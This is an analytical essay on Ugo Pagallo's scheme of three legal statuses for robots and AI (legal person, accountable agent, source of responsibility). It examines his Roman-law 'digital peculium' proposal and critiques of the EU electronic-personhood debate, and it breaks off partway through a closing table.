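# Ugo Pagallo on legal statuses for robots and AI between tool and person

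## What three legal statuses does Pagallo distinguish?

Ugo Pagallo is a legal scholar at the University of Turin who studies the law of robots and artificial intelligence. He argues that a legal system can let some machines create obligations, and even bear limited responsibility for them, without making the machines persons. He developed the idea in a 2011 paper, summarized it in his book *The Laws of Robots* (2013), and defended it in two 2018 papers. By then, European politicians and researchers were arguing over whether robots should become "electronic persons".

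Pagallo starts from a practical problem about who pays. Suppose a manufacturer lets a program buy its steel, and the program, which has learned from thousands of earlier deals, orders ten times what the factory can use. The steel merchant wants to be paid, but the manufacturer never decided on the order and the programmers could not have predicted it. Who owes the merchant, if anyone? The same question comes up outside contracts, for example when a delivery robot that has learned a new route knocks down a cyclist. Pagallo (2018) observed in *Apples, oranges, robots* that machines could already send bids, accept offers, request quotes, negotiate deals and execute contracts.

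Most legal systems have treated robots as simple tools, as Pagallo (2018) noted in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*. Under this approach, whatever a program does in a transaction counts as the act of the person who uses it, so a manufacturer whose program orders steel pays for it. The approach is old, and German jurists were already publishing books on the law of automata in the 1890s.

In *Killers, fridges, and slaves* (2011), Pagallo had given two reasons to doubt that this would always be enough. Robots that learn from their surroundings become unpredictable for their designers as well as their users. Unlike a toaster, they also act on people's behalf. He quoted the roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro's worry that a rule placing all responsibility on the owner might scare people away from using robots, or might unfairly protect manufacturers whose poor designs were partly to blame.

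### Persons, agents and three conditions of responsibility

The argument depends on a few legal terms that sound more familiar than they are.

*Legal Personhood* (Kurki 2023) gives the usual definition of a legal person as a being that holds rights or duties under a legal system, or at least can hold rights. Human beings and companies are legal persons, though legal systems long denied full personhood to slaves and women. A legal person does not need a mind. The fourteenth-century jurist Bartolus called a monastery a fictitious person that still stood in law for a real one, and more recently lawmakers and courts have extended personhood to rivers.

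In law, an agent acts for one person, the principal, in dealings with another, the counterparty. When a purchasing clerk signs a supply contract, for example, the contract binds the firm. The clerk today is also a legal person, but Pagallo holds that an agent need not be one.

He then needs a way to sort the situations in which somebody may or may not have to answer for harm or for a broken obligation. He uses three conditions:

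- Immunity means that nobody is liable. Pagallo's example is the principle of legality in criminal law, under which there is no crime and no punishment unless a law already provides for them.
- Strict liability does not depend on fault. An editor may have to answer for what a newspaper prints, and a manufacturer for a defective product, however careful each of them was.
- Liability for fault requires that someone did wrong, either on purpose or by failing to take reasonable care against harm they could have foreseen. The 2018 table labels it "unjust damages".

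### The statuses and the nine cases

Against these conditions Pagallo sets three statuses that a robot might have.

The highest is that of a legal person, with rights and duties of its own. A business corporation is the standard artificial example.

The next status down is the accountable agent, which creates rights and obligations in civil law (contracts, property and compensation, as opposed to crime). It may act in someone else's interest or its own. Pagallo's example comes from ancient Rome, where enslaved people managed estates, ran banks and traded. Roman law classed them as things and gave most of them no claims against their masters. Yet their contracts were binding, and Pagallo describes them as accountable "to a certain degree" in business.

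The lowest status is a source of responsibility for others. Here the robot's behaviour matters to the law only because it makes a human or company liable, as a defective product or a straying animal does.

The table in *Apples, oranges, robots* crosses the statuses with the conditions:

| Status of the AI robot | Immunity | Strict liability | Liability for fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal person | I-1 | SL-1 | UD-1 |
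| Accountable agent | I-2 | SL-2 | UD-2 |
| Source of responsibility | I-3 | SL-3 | UD-3 |

Each row of the table covers one status, and the liability rule changes from column to column. In the bottom row, the delivery robot itself never owes the cyclist anything. In UD-3 the operator pays if she was careless, for instance because she skipped the robot's maintenance. In SL-3 the operator or the manufacturer pays even if nobody was careless. In I-3 nobody is liable, so the cyclist bears the loss.

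The next row up has the same three possibilities, but the robot's own act can create the obligation, and the money might come from a fund attached to the machine (Pagallo's "digital peculium"). In the top row, the robot would be liable in its own name, as a company is, and would have rights as well as duties.

Pagallo fills the cells only with codes, and the columns matter much less to his argument than the rows. He nearly always cites the three codes of a row together, and nothing in the paper depends on the difference between, say, SL-2 and UD-2. The immunity column is the least clearly defined. Its meaning is clear in criminal law, where whatever the law does not prohibit is allowed. In civil law, as he says, judges often reason by analogy from existing rules to decide who is liable, so a gap in the written rules need not leave anyone immune. Pagallo never explains what I-2 would mean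 in a contract dispute.

Pagallo also sorts cases by how hard they are. In some, new technology leaves the existing rules untouched. In others, it unsettles the rules, but lawyers can still reach a clear answer by analogy and general principles. In the hardest cases, experts disagree about what the terms mean, how they fit together or which principles apply. He places the debate over the status of robots in this last group, so he thinks it is worth clarifying the vocabulary first.

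### Why six cases remain

Having drawn nine cases, Pagallo sets three aside and confines the other six to civil law.

Pagallo says hardly anyone in criminal law is debating whether robots should count as agents or persons. The current debate is about when commanders and political authorities are responsible for the actions of autonomous weapons, which diplomats have discussed for years at United Nations meetings on conventional weapons. This question belongs in the bottom row because it is about human responsibility. Robots might also create gaps in criminal law that legislators would have to close by statute, as they did for computer crimes in the early 1990s.

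He drops the bottom row of the civil-law table for a similar reason. It raises difficult questions about what an owner could have foreseen, what counts as negligence, and whether a product becomes "defective" by changing its own decision rules after the sale. But people who argue about these questions agree that the robot is only a source of liability for someone else. His subject is the confusion between accountable agents and legal persons, so he keeps the two upper rows and says the rest would need its own paper.

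The division of labour is reasonable for a paper about confusions, but it has a drawback, because the bottom row, robots as tools, is the main alternative to the accountable agent. If a well-drafted strict liability rule made the manufacturer or the operator pay in every case that matters, there would be little need for the middle status. Pagallo criticises the robots-as-tools approach later in the paper, but without having worked through its three cases.

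### From killers, fridges and slaves to three statuses

The scheme began as a set of images. In 2011 Pagallo sorted the public's ideas about robots into three: killers, fridges and slaves.

The killer comes from science fiction and military robotics, and raises the question of whether a robot could itself be guilty of homicide. The fridge is a more sober comparison. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had written that robots can do their tasks well "even if they have the intelligence of a refrigerator", and if robots are seen this way, the law needs only the rules it already has for appliances. Pagallo developed the image of the slave furthest. Like an enslaved manager in Rome, a robot might legally be a thing and still make decisions that change its master's rights and debts.

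Pagallo argued that a robot that kills should not be blamed or punished, drawing on Floridi and J. W. Sanders's distinction between moral accountability and moral responsibility. In their sense, an agent is accountable if it is the source of an action that we can call good or evil, but responsible only if it makes sense to praise or blame it. HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be accountable for the deaths it caused, provided it met their conditions for being an agent, but not responsible for them. People could repair, disconnect or delete such a machine, but accusing it of a moral wrong would be "ridiculous". Pagallo added that the usual reasons for punishment do not apply either. A robot cannot pay a debt to society or come to understand why it should not repeat an evil act, and punishing one would hardly deter human beings from similar wrongs.

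This distinction helps Pagallo less than the shared word "accountable" suggests. It does show that the law can attach consequences to a machine's behaviour without blaming the machine. But animals and small children are also accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense, and when a dog bites someone, the law holds the owner liable. Their argument therefore doesn't settle whether a robot should be an accountable agent in Pagallo's legal sense or merely a source of responsibility. The case for the middle status depends on the Roman comparison, because enslaved traders, unlike dogs, could make binding contracts.

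In 2011 Pagallo had not yet separated the two ideas. For contracts, he compared robots to slaves. For accidents, he compared them to children, pets and employees, and described the coming change as a new kind of human responsibility for the behaviour of others, which is the lowest status in his later terms. He also left open whether robots might be legal persons.

The second chapter of *The Laws of Robots* treats legal personhood, accountability in contracts and human responsibility for a robot's behaviour as separate levels of analysis. Both 2018 papers keep that division but word it slightly differently. *Vital, Sophia, and Co* describes legal persons as having "constitutional rights", while *Apples, oranges, robots* describes them as having rights and duties of their own. Only the second wording comfortably fits a company, since Pagallo says that most European companies lack political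 rights such as freedom of speech.

Pagallo uses "agenthood" in two senses, which causes more trouble. When *Apples, oranges, robots* introduces the list, the word covers all three statuses, so even a robot treated as a defective product has some form of agenthood. A few pages later, "the legal agenthood of AI robots" refers only to the accountable agent, in contrast to the legal person. His claim that it is an empirical matter whether robots should have agenthood makes sense only in this narrow sense. A reader who still has the broad sense in mind will think he is asking whether robots should have any legal relevance at all, which nobody disputes. The term on his own list, "accountable agent", avoids this confusion.

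### A product, a board member and a citizen

Pagallo's modern cases show how much the statuses differ. For example, a household robot whose faulty arm injures its owner is a source of responsibility, and whoever made the robot is legally responsible for the injury.

The British firm Aging Analytics developed a program called Vital to find promising investments in treatments for age-related conditions. In May 2014, Deep Knowledge, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, appointed the program to its board. Two years later, the Finnish company Tieto gave a program called Alicia T. a voting seat on a management team. Pagallo suggests that giving such programs the status of accountable agent "may even make sense".

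Sophia is a humanoid robot built by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia made it a citizen, and the next month the United Nations Development Programme named it an "Innovation Champion". Citizenship falls under legal personhood, a status Pagallo sees no justification for giving to robots such as Sophia. Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, points out that Sophia follows a simple algorithm and that most of its statements are pre-written.

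Pagallo uses these examples to show that one can accept a legal role for Vital and reject Sophia's citizenship without contradiction. But Vital is a rather weak example of the middle status. A private firm announced the appointment, and Pagallo cites no rule of company law that recognised it. Vital gave advice that people valued, but he does not describe it as making contracts or owing anything to anyone. The program that buys steel is closer to what his definition requires.

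### Electronic persons

The two 2018 papers contributed to a political dispute. In February 2017 the European Parliament had adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, with recommendations to the European Commission, the body that proposes EU legislation. Under one option for the Commission to study, listed in paragraph 59(f), the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Electronic personality might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

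Pagallo finds it unclear whether Parliament meant full legal personhood, accountability in contracts and business, or both. The words "persons" and "personality" belong to the highest status, but an accountable agent with funds could perform the tasks that the paragraph assigns to these persons, such as paying for damage and dealing with third parties.

In April 2018 a group of specialists in AI, robotics and law published an open letter to the Commission rejecting the proposal on technical, legal and ethical grounds. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott, in a passage posted on the Substack newsletter michaelgheller, puts the number of signatories at more than 150. They considered three models for a robot's legal status: the natural person, the legal entity such as a company, and the Anglo-Saxon trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. They concluded that legal personality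 for a robot was "inappropriate whatever the legal status model".

Pagallo agrees with the signatories that today's robots should not be full legal persons, but he objects that they also oppose, on principle, any status for robots as accountable agents. He may be reading more into the letter than its central sentence contains. That sentence is about legal personality, which a Roman slave lacked even when he had a fund to trade with.

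## How could a robot answer for its own debts?

A Roman master could let a slave trade with a limited sum and often owed the slave's creditors no more than that. In *Contracts*, the fourth chapter of *The Laws of Robots*, Pagallo (2013) proposed a similar fund for robots that make deals.

Pagallo does not think every robot needs one. The da Vinci surgical system, for example, works in an operating theatre under a surgeon's control, and he considers ordinary law adequate for dealing with its failures. Roland Mracek sued the manufacturer after a prostate operation in Philadelphia in 2005. He said the machine had flashed error messages, shut down and failed to restart, and he blamed it for lasting injuries. He brought no expert report, and two courts ruled against him for lack of evidence that the breakdown had caused his injuries. With better evidence, he might have won under the same rules.

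Trading programs are a harder case because they settle the terms of contracts themselves. In laboratory markets, even "zero intelligence" agents have outperformed untrained human traders, though they also produce bubbles and crashes. These agents make random bids and offers, subject only to a rule against trading at a known loss.

### The robots-as-tools approach

The usual rule is that a program's deals bind its user. An American model law of 1999 applied this rule even where nobody had reviewed what the program did. A United Nations working group on electronic contracts explained the rule on the ground that a tool "has no independent volition of its own".

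Pagallo breaks the approach into four steps, in which a robot R acts for a principal P and deals with a counterparty C:

1. R negotiates and makes a contract with C on P's behalf.
2. The contract binds P directly, because everything R does counts as P's own act.
3. P cannot escape by saying that she never intended the contract, or that R made a decisive mistake.
4. If R behaved erratically, P can claim against its designer or producer. She must prove that R was defective, that the defect existed while the manufacturer still controlled R, and that it caused her loss.

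The factory has paid for its surplus steel and can recover the money only by proving that the program was defective, but the program may have worked just as its designers intended.

Pagallo has three objections. One concerns why P has to pay. Someone who lets a program decide whether to buy, and on what terms, has not chosen those terms herself. Pagallo follows the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor, who compares her to a person who entrusts a deal to a human agent rather than one who merely sends a message. P owes the money because she delegated the decision, which explains her debt better but doesn't change how much she owes.

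He also objects that P should not always have to pay. Suppose a program offers a machine worth 50,000 euros for 50 euros. C should realise this is a mistake, and contract law often lets a party annul a deal when the other side should have noticed such a basic error. Pagallo wants P to have the same protection when the robot makes the mistake. Under step 3 she has no such protection, but lawmakers could correct that step without giving R any status.

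Finally, he objects that the approach does not distinguish the company that runs a robot from the person who uses it. He calls the result a "Hegelian night" in which all kinds of responsibility look grey.

### Who should pay for which mistake?

Pagallo separates these cases using three kinds of error from Samir Chopra and Laurence White's book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). In a specification error, the instructions are wrong, for instance because someone typed in the wrong price. In an induction error, a program with some discretion wrongly infers from the contracts its principal has accepted that she would accept another one. The steel order might be an induction error. In a malfunction, the software or hardware fails.

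His Table 4.1 shows who should answer for each error:

| | Specification | Induction | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Sometimes no |
| User | Yes | No | Sometimes no |
| Third party | No | No | Sometimes yes |

The table merges two situations that Chopra and White discuss separately, so read on its own, it seems to show that both the operator and the user are liable for a specification error.

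Chopra and White want each loss to fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. When Amazon sells a book through its own website, the operator, Amazon, is the principal. It should bear specification and induction errors, because a customer who sees a very cheap book may reasonably think it is a special offer. When someone bids on eBay through its automatic bidding system, the user is the principal. She should answer for her own instructions, and eBay for the program's bad inferences, since eBay controls the design. In both cases, the other party may have to bear the loss from a malfunction that was obvious to them.

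In the table, every loss falls on a human being or a company, and none falls on the robot. Courts could divide most of these losses through the rules on mistake and the contract between operator and user. The table is therefore a good argument against a crude tools approach, but it does little to show that robots should be accountable agents. Pagallo's stronger argument is that the risk of ruin could put people off using robots, as Asaro feared.

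### The Roman fund and the notice outside the shop

The head of a Roman household could give a slave, or a son still under his power, money or property to manage. This fund, the peculium, remained the master's property, but the law treated it as separate for some purposes. Pagallo writes that the master's liability was usually limited to the value of the fund, and he describes the peculium as a kind of early limited company. Andrew Katz had already suggested in 2008 that the peculium could be adapted for artificial agents.

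Customers also had to know what a slave was allowed to do. Pagallo quotes the rules on shop managers from the Digest, the collection of jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century. An owner could post a notice forbidding people to contract with his manager or setting conditions for doing so. The notice had to be posted in front of the shop, in plain letters that could easily be read from the ground, and in Greek or Latin depending on the place. If rain or age destroyed the notice, the owner lost its protection. If the manager took it down to deceive a customer, the owner was still liable, unless the customer had joined in the fraud.

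### Two versions of the digital peculium

Pagallo then proposes two different arrangements, one straight after the other, under the same name.

In the first, the owner still owes the debt, but only up to the value of the robot's fund plus any compulsory insurance. The counterparty knows that money is set aside to pay the debt.

In the second, the law would bar claims against designers, manufacturers, operators and users, so that "only robots would be held liable". The counterparty would no longer need to ask whether the robot had exceeded its powers, or who had given it those powers. Users and operators would not be liable for malfunctions or for errors of induction and specification.

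The second version undoes much of Table 4.1. Pagallo had just argued that people should answer for the wrong instructions they give, but under this version they would not. The change also makes the robot look much more like a company, a comparison Pagallo draws himself. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and her co-authors have warned that people could use robots as liability shields, and their warning applies most strongly to this version.

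Here is an example, with invented figures, of what the first version would change. Suppose the steel-buying program has a fund of 10,000 euros, and insurance covers up to 50,000 euros more once the fund is empty. The program makes a bad deal that leaves the merchant with a loss. The fund is full at the start of each row.

| Merchant's loss | Tools approach: factory pays | First version: fund pays | First version: insurer pays | First version: merchant bears |
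|---|---|---|---|---|
| €8,000 | €8,000 | €8,000 | €0 | €0 |
| €40,000 | €40,000 | €10,000 | €30,000 | €0 |
| €80,000 | €80,000 | €10,000 | €50,000 | €20,000 |

The factory can now lose no more than the 10,000 euros it put into the fund, apart from its insurance premiums. But if the loss is 80,000 euros, the merchant bears the last 20,000, despite not having chosen the program or been able to test it. The first version limits only the owner's liability, so the merchant might still be able to sue the program's designer for the 20,000 if the designer had been careless. In the second version, the same 60,000 euros might be available, but the merchant could not sue even a careless designer for the rest.

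A merchant who knew the limit in advance could charge more, ask for a guarantee or refuse to deal. He would also need to know how much was left in the fund that day. If the program had just lost 8,000 euros on another deal, only 2,000 would remain. Roman customers could read on a shop notice what the manager was allowed to do, and a digital notice would also have to show the fund's current balance.

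### A travel assistant and a shared car

Pagallo's example of a contracting robot is "i-Jeeves", a personal assistant that plans a professor's lecture tour. The professor has invitations from Oxford, Barcelona, Heidelberg, Athens and Paris, and i-Jeeves compares routes by cost, time and average weather. It might report back and let the professor decide, or book the flights and hotels itself. If it books them, he argues, the bookings would be valid, the fund would assure the hotels of payment, and the professor would risk only a limited amount.

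The shared self-driving car is more complicated because it has many users, none of whom controls how it drives. Pagallo imagines cars that accept passengers' offers and make contracts with them. A fund attached to the car could pay for damage the car caused, while users and operators would not be liable for unpredictable malfunctions. In 2018 Pagallo compared such a fund to the public funds that many countries, including Italy, set up for victims of road accidents in addition to compulsory insurance. The comparison is imperfect because a single serious crash could empty a fund attached to one car, whereas a public fund spreads the cost of accidents over many people.

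Someone would also have to decide how much money to put into the fund. In 2013 Pagallo expected Google's driverless cars and a European research programme to supply enough data on accidents and their costs. By 2018 he was less confident and wrote that such data were often missing. He quoted a warning from research sponsored by the US Navy that people might have to "use the first deaths to determine the level of risk".

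Pagallo also admits that a fund works best between parties who have chosen to deal with each other, while robots can injure people who never agreed to anything. His example is a robot nanny that cares for someone's elderly mother and hurts one of her acquaintances. In 2011 he had suggested that the owner's liability for injuries might also stop at the fund plus compulsory insurance. In the book he says that the fund might cover some injuries, such as those from road accidents, but that many others need ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs outside contracts. Depending on the robot, the right model might be the rules for dangerous animals, for negligent supervision or for employees. This retreat is sensible, because a cyclist has no chance to ask about a car's fund before it hits her, unlike the steel merchant, who could have asked before signing.

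### Registers, insurance and data processors

The fund is one of several ways Pagallo lists to make robots accountable without making them persons. Some scholars would register robots as states register companies. Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry" in the 1990s, along with an insurance scheme. Anthony Bellia suggested giving programs capital of their own, and Sartor wanted the people who deal with programs to be able to check the programs' financial position. Several of these measures would work best together, since a fund is of little use to a merchant who cannot find out what it contains. But insurance requires no legal status for the robot, just as owners can insure cars without anyone treating the car as an agent.

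Pagallo also mentions a proposal by Francesco Pizzetti, a former head of Italy's data protection authority, to treat some AI systems as "data processors" under Article 28 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. A processor handles personal data on behalf of a controller, who decides why and how to use the data. The role resembles an agent's, but it fits AI systems poorly. The regulation defines a processor as a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or "other body", so an AI system could qualify only under a very broad reading of "other body". Article 28 also requires a binding contract or other legal act between processor and controller, and Pagallo does not say how the AI system would enter into one.

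### Did Roman law really limit the master's liability?

Roman-law scholars support part of the comparison. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, describe an indirect form of limited liability as one of the main advantages of running a business through a slave. Zwalve (2002), in *Callistus' Case. Some Legal Aspects of Roman Business Activities*, calls slaves who traded with a peculium the Roman equivalent of modern companies. But this limit on liability had exceptions, which complicate Pagallo's comparison.

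In about 222, Callistus, who had made a contract with a slave, asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could recover more than the peculium from the slave's owner. The emperor's office confirmed that owners were normally liable only up to the value of the peculium. But an owner also had to pay for any benefit he had received from the slave's dealings, and he owed the full debt if he had put the slave in charge of a business and the contract was part of that business.

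Zwalve explains that a master also had unlimited liability when he authorised a particular contract or put a slave in command of a ship. The dissertation *Principal's liability based on praepositio and iussum* likewise describes the principal's liability in these actions as unlimited. For ships, the jurists gave a practical reason: customers often had neither the time nor the opportunity to check a captain's standing before dealing with him.

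An owner who appointed a manager or captain was bound only by contracts within the scope of the appointment. If he had told a captain to carry only vegetables or hemp, a contract to carry marble did not bind him. This protection could fail. Zwalve tells of a slave whose master had put him in charge of a moneylending business. The slave branched out into other financial services, ran up debts and fled with the cash. The emperor's legal advisers thought the master should not have to pay for business he had never authorised. The emperor Severus decided that he should. Zwalve thinks this was because the master had let the slave carry on for so long.

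Pagallo's main example of a slave in business is the *institor*, a shop manager whose owner had unlimited liability. The rules about the public notice also come from the law on these managers, so Pagallo has combined the notice from one part of Roman law with the limit on liability from another.

In the steel example, a factory that puts a program in charge of buying its steel is more like an owner who appoints a manager than a master who gives a slave capital to trade with separately. If that comparison holds, a Roman court would have made the factory pay all 80,000 euros, as the tools approach does.

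The peculium was also weaker security than Pagallo suggests. A master could first deduct whatever the slave owed him, and Zwalve thinks there was usually very little left after that. The creditor who acted first was in the best position to claim the rest. If the master knew that his slave was trading with the fund, creditors could bring a different action that gave them a share of it. A modern law would need to stop owners from emptying the fund before creditors reached it.

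The peculium also didn't limit a master's liability when a slave injured someone. According to Zwalve, masters were liable for such wrongs on the same basis as for damage done by their animals, so in these cases the slave was only a source of responsibility.

Zwalve's account of Roman law also weakens the case for giving the robot a special status. He says Roman law treated the fund, or peculium, rather than the slave as a sort of fictitious person. The jurist Papirius Fronto compared the peculium to a human being because it was born, grew, shrank and died. A modern legislature could likewise create a protected fund and leave the robot as a thing. It could also cap the owner's liability, whether or not Roman law did, but it would need modern reasons. Pagallo wrote in 2018 that his conclusions did not call for adopting any Roman solution.

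### The objection to comparing robots with slaves

The comparison also raises an ethical objection, because the peculium helped owners profit from the people they enslaved. Zwalve says humane feeling had very little to do with it. The peculium worked partly because slaves could save up to buy their freedom, which gave them a strong reason to trade well. Critics fear that using the peculium as a model for robots treats slavery as a clever piece of commercial law and revives a legal category halfway between person and thing.

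Pagallo had replied in 2011 that the parallel did not mean people should treat robots as slaves. He thought that robots might deserve respect and protection as "informational objects", and that the law might even punish owners who destroyed their artificial companions without justification. He does not address the part of the objection that concerns the enslaved people in the comparison. He could have pointed out that free sons under their father's power also had a peculium, so the device did not depend on slavery. But sons were Roman citizens, and Pagallo needed a Roman example of an agent that could make binding contracts without being a legal person.

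## Which four confusions does he find, and do his corrections hold?

In *Apples, oranges, robots*, Pagallo calls accountable agents apples and legal persons oranges. He blames much of the debate over electronic persons on four arguments that confuse the two.

### Does an agent have to be a person?

Pagallo quotes the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who wrote in 2011 that a computer agent would need legal personhood to qualify as a legal agent. He suspects that the European Parliament also confused legal agency with legal personhood. If Hildebrandt is right, a robot could not have the middle status of agent without also having the highest status, that of a legal person.

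Pagallo replies that some agents have not been persons. His examples are Roman slaves and the European Union, which he says existed for almost two decades without legal personality and still acted as an agent.

The dates are roughly right. The Maastricht Treaty created the Union in 1993 without expressly making it a legal person, and the Lisbon Treaty made it one in December 2009. But until then the Union worked alongside the European Community, which had been a legal person under its founding treaty since 1958. The Community signed the trade agreements and employed the officials, so the contracting party was usually a legal person.

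The Union did act in its own name in foreign policy. From 2001 it made agreements with other countries about its missions abroad, and many lawyers concluded that it already had legal personality by implication. They had a well-known precedent in the International Court of Justice's 1949 advisory opinion that the United Nations was an international person. The UN Charter did not say so, but the Court reasoned that the organisation could not do its work otherwise. Pagallo could answer that lawyers who infer personality from action are making the mistake he describes, but then his example will persuade only people who already agree with him.

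Pagallo had also conceded in *The Laws of Robots* that French and Italian law require an agent to have legal personality, but the 2018 paper omits this. Where that rule applies, Hildebrandt's claim correctly describes the law, and a legislature would have to change the rule before a robot could be an agent.

Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, describe the continental rules as more permissive. They write that only the principal needs legal capacity, and they think a machine could play a role like an agent's and make deals that bind the person who set it to work. But lacking the capacity to contract is different from lacking legal personality. Italian law lets a minor who understands a deal make it on an adult's behalf, and the minor is still a legal person.

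Pagallo is right that being an agent does not in itself make something a person, since a legislature can write the rule either way. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, a paper modelled on his, also holds that personhood generally presumes agency but not the reverse. She uses "agent" to mean anything that can act, though, rather than a representative. Of Pagallo's two examples, only the Roman slave clearly supports him.

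### Should an agent be a person?

The next argument is moral. Its proponents accept that a robot could be an agent without being a person, but think we ought to make it a person anyway. Pagallo calls them the "Front of Robotic Liberation".

Pagallo cites J. Storrs Hall, whose book *Beyond AI* (2007) describes a robot that "will act like a moral agent in many ways". Hall thinks it would be conscious to the extent that it sums up its actions in a single story about itself, and would have free will to the extent that it uses this story to weigh what to do next. He also thinks rewards and punishments would influence its behaviour. Pagallo also cites Chopra and White, who suggest that legal personhood for robots would avoid debates that recall slavery.

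Pagallo replies that lawmakers might make robots accountable agents to help business run efficiently, whereas they recognise human beings as persons because of human dignity, consciousness and the capacity to suffer. Anyone who wants robots recognised as persons must first show that robots have some of these qualities, and Pagallo thinks today's robots lack most of them.

This is a good answer to Hall. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, the legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2019) similarly separates the question of whether an AI matters for its own sake from whether it can do business. He argues that an AI can make a contract without feeling anything about it, as long as its business partners can rely on it to adjust its behaviour after signing.

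Kurki also imagines a society that comes to believe household robots feel pain and passes a Robot Welfare Act against cruelty to them. The robots would then have rights, but he doubts that they would be legal persons, because animals have similar protection and are not legal persons. On this view, even a robot that could suffer would not automatically belong in Pagallo's top row.

Chopra and White are harder to answer this way, because their argument in the passage Pagallo quotes does not depend on consciousness. They worry about "uncomfortable parallels with the past", and the efficiency of the middle status does not answer that worry, since the peculium was efficient too.

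Dignity cannot be the only reason for legal personhood either, because companies have none.

### Should robots be persons in the way companies are?

Companies are legal persons largely because this makes business easier. If robots are allowed to make contracts for the same reason, perhaps they should be legal persons on the same terms. Pagallo says registering robots like corporations has been a popular idea among experts, citing Karnow and Emily Weitzenboeck. The signatories of the 2018 open letter strongly opposed it. Pagallo thinks both sides overlook other ways of making a robot accountable, and he makes three replies.

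He first says the letter's list of models was incomplete, because lawmakers could use registers, insurance or a digital peculium without creating anything like a corporation. He is right about insurance, but a registered robot with its own fund and a limit on its owner's liability already has much of what makes a company useful.

He then points out that corporate personhood varies from country to country. He says that most companies in the EU, unlike American companies, lack privacy rights and freedom of speech. He adds that corporations cannot be criminally responsible in the civil law tradition of continental Europe.

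These claims are too sweeping. The European Court of Human Rights applied the right to freedom of expression to a Swiss company, Autronic, in 1990. In 2002 it found that French inspectors had violated the privacy rights of a road-building company, Colas Est, by searching its offices. The Netherlands has let prosecutors charge companies with crimes in general since 1976, and France has held companies criminally liable since 1994. Germany, by contrast, punishes them with administrative fines.

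Pagallo's general point still holds, because countries do give companies different rights and duties. But this variation also weakens his sharp distinction between persons and accountable agents. If a company can be a person with more rights in one country than in another, an accountable agent might just be a person with very few rights.

Finally, Pagallo argues that the value of a legal status for robots is an empirical question. *Nature* warned in April 2018 that electronic personhood "risks misplacing moral responsibility, causal accountability and legal liability". Pagallo replies that this risk depends on how lawmakers design the status, so they should try out designs before rejecting all of them on principle.

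Trials could show how often a robot's fund runs out, but not who ought to bear the loss when it does. In the steel example, a trial might show that merchants lose their last 20,000 euros once in a thousand deals. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether it is fair to make merchants bear that loss so that factories can limit their own.

### Can a robot be a person if nobody can hold it to account?

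Pagallo calls the fourth argument the trickiest. In 2017 Bryson and her co-authors warned of two abuses that might follow if robots became legal persons.

Bryson and her co-authors describe how people could use robots as liability shields. A firm gives a risky job to a robot, the robot causes harm, and the victim can hold only the robot liable. They compare this to the collapse of the International Tin Council, which a group of states used to support the price of tin. The Council borrowed heavily and became insolvent when the price fell. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states, but the English courts refused to make the states pay.

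In the other case, the robot itself violates someone's rights and has no money left. A human being who cannot pay might still apologise or go to prison, but these remedies make little sense for a robot. When people misuse a company, a court can "pierce the corporate veil" and make its owners pay, though courts rarely do so. If a robot works without instructions from anyone, there might be no owner to make pay.

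Pagallo takes both dangers seriously, but he objects to the conclusion that a robot cannot be a person if nobody can hold it to account. Young children and people with severe mental illnesses are legal persons whether or not they can answer for what they do. His other examples of legal persons include the Whanganui River and Te Urewera, a former national park, in New Zealand; the Ganges and Yamuna rivers in India; and the ecosystem of Ecuador. Pagallo thinks we should instead ask why legal systems grant personhood and whether robots meet the requirements.

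Some of his examples are weak. India's Supreme Court had suspended the ruling on the Ganges and the Yamuna in July 2017, a year before his paper appeared. Kurki denies that a river can be a legal person, whatever a legislature declares, because he thinks a river has no value for its own sake and so nobody can owe it anything. But the example of children is enough to show that personhood does not always require accountability.

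Bryson and her co-authors had not claimed that it does. They had discussed the same rivers and parks as examples of legal persons with only a few rights. Their argument weighs drawbacks against benefits. A child's moral claim to the law's protection outweighs the child's inability to pay for damage. They see no such claim for robots, and a robot, unlike a river, can order steel.

They also see personhood as a collection of rights and obligations that the law can grant separately, rather than as all or nothing. A robot with its own debts would therefore be a legal person to that extent, even if Pagallo called it an accountable agent. The two abuses they describe could also arise under his middle status, because a capped fund shields the owner and can run out of money.

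A fairer criticism of their paper is that, after arguing that lawmakers should consider each right and obligation separately, they advise against legal personality for robots in general. Bertolini and Episcopo reject this blanket exclusion. They accept that personality could do harm in some cases, but think a narrow form might be useful in others, such as for trading programs on financial markets. A register could list each program, its permitted tasks and the person it represents.

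Waltermann also answers the worry about shields by arguing that the law can hold the AI and the people or companies behind it responsible at the same time. This fits Pagallo's first version of the digital peculium, in which a merchant can still sue a careless designer, but it rules out the second, in which only the robot is liable. It also creates a problem for Pagallo, because if the owner had to pay whatever the fund did not cover, the merchant would be safe but the fund would no longer protect the owner from ruin.

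### Is an accountable agent already a small person?

All four corrections assume that accountable agents and legal persons are different things. Yet Pagallo defines a legal person as having rights and duties of its own, and an accountable agent may have debts of its own. By his definition, then, some accountable agents seem to be legal persons.

Kurki cites Pagallo's definition as an example of what he calls the orthodox view, and thinks it is too broad. Animals have some legal rights, and so did slaves, but lawyers do not class either as persons. Kurki instead describes legal personhood as a bundle of separate features, including owning property, making contracts, being liable for wrongs, enjoying basic protections such as the right to life, and not being anyone else's property. Something can have several of these features without being a person, and no single feature determines whether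 it is one.

For AI systems in business, Kurki asks how far the AI's property is separate from its owner's and how freely the AI can make deals. His examples run from an ordinary trading program to an AI in charge of a company that nobody owns:

| Arrangement | Separate property? | Who controls the deals? | Is the AI a legal person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's trading program | No | Every deal counts as the bank's own | No |
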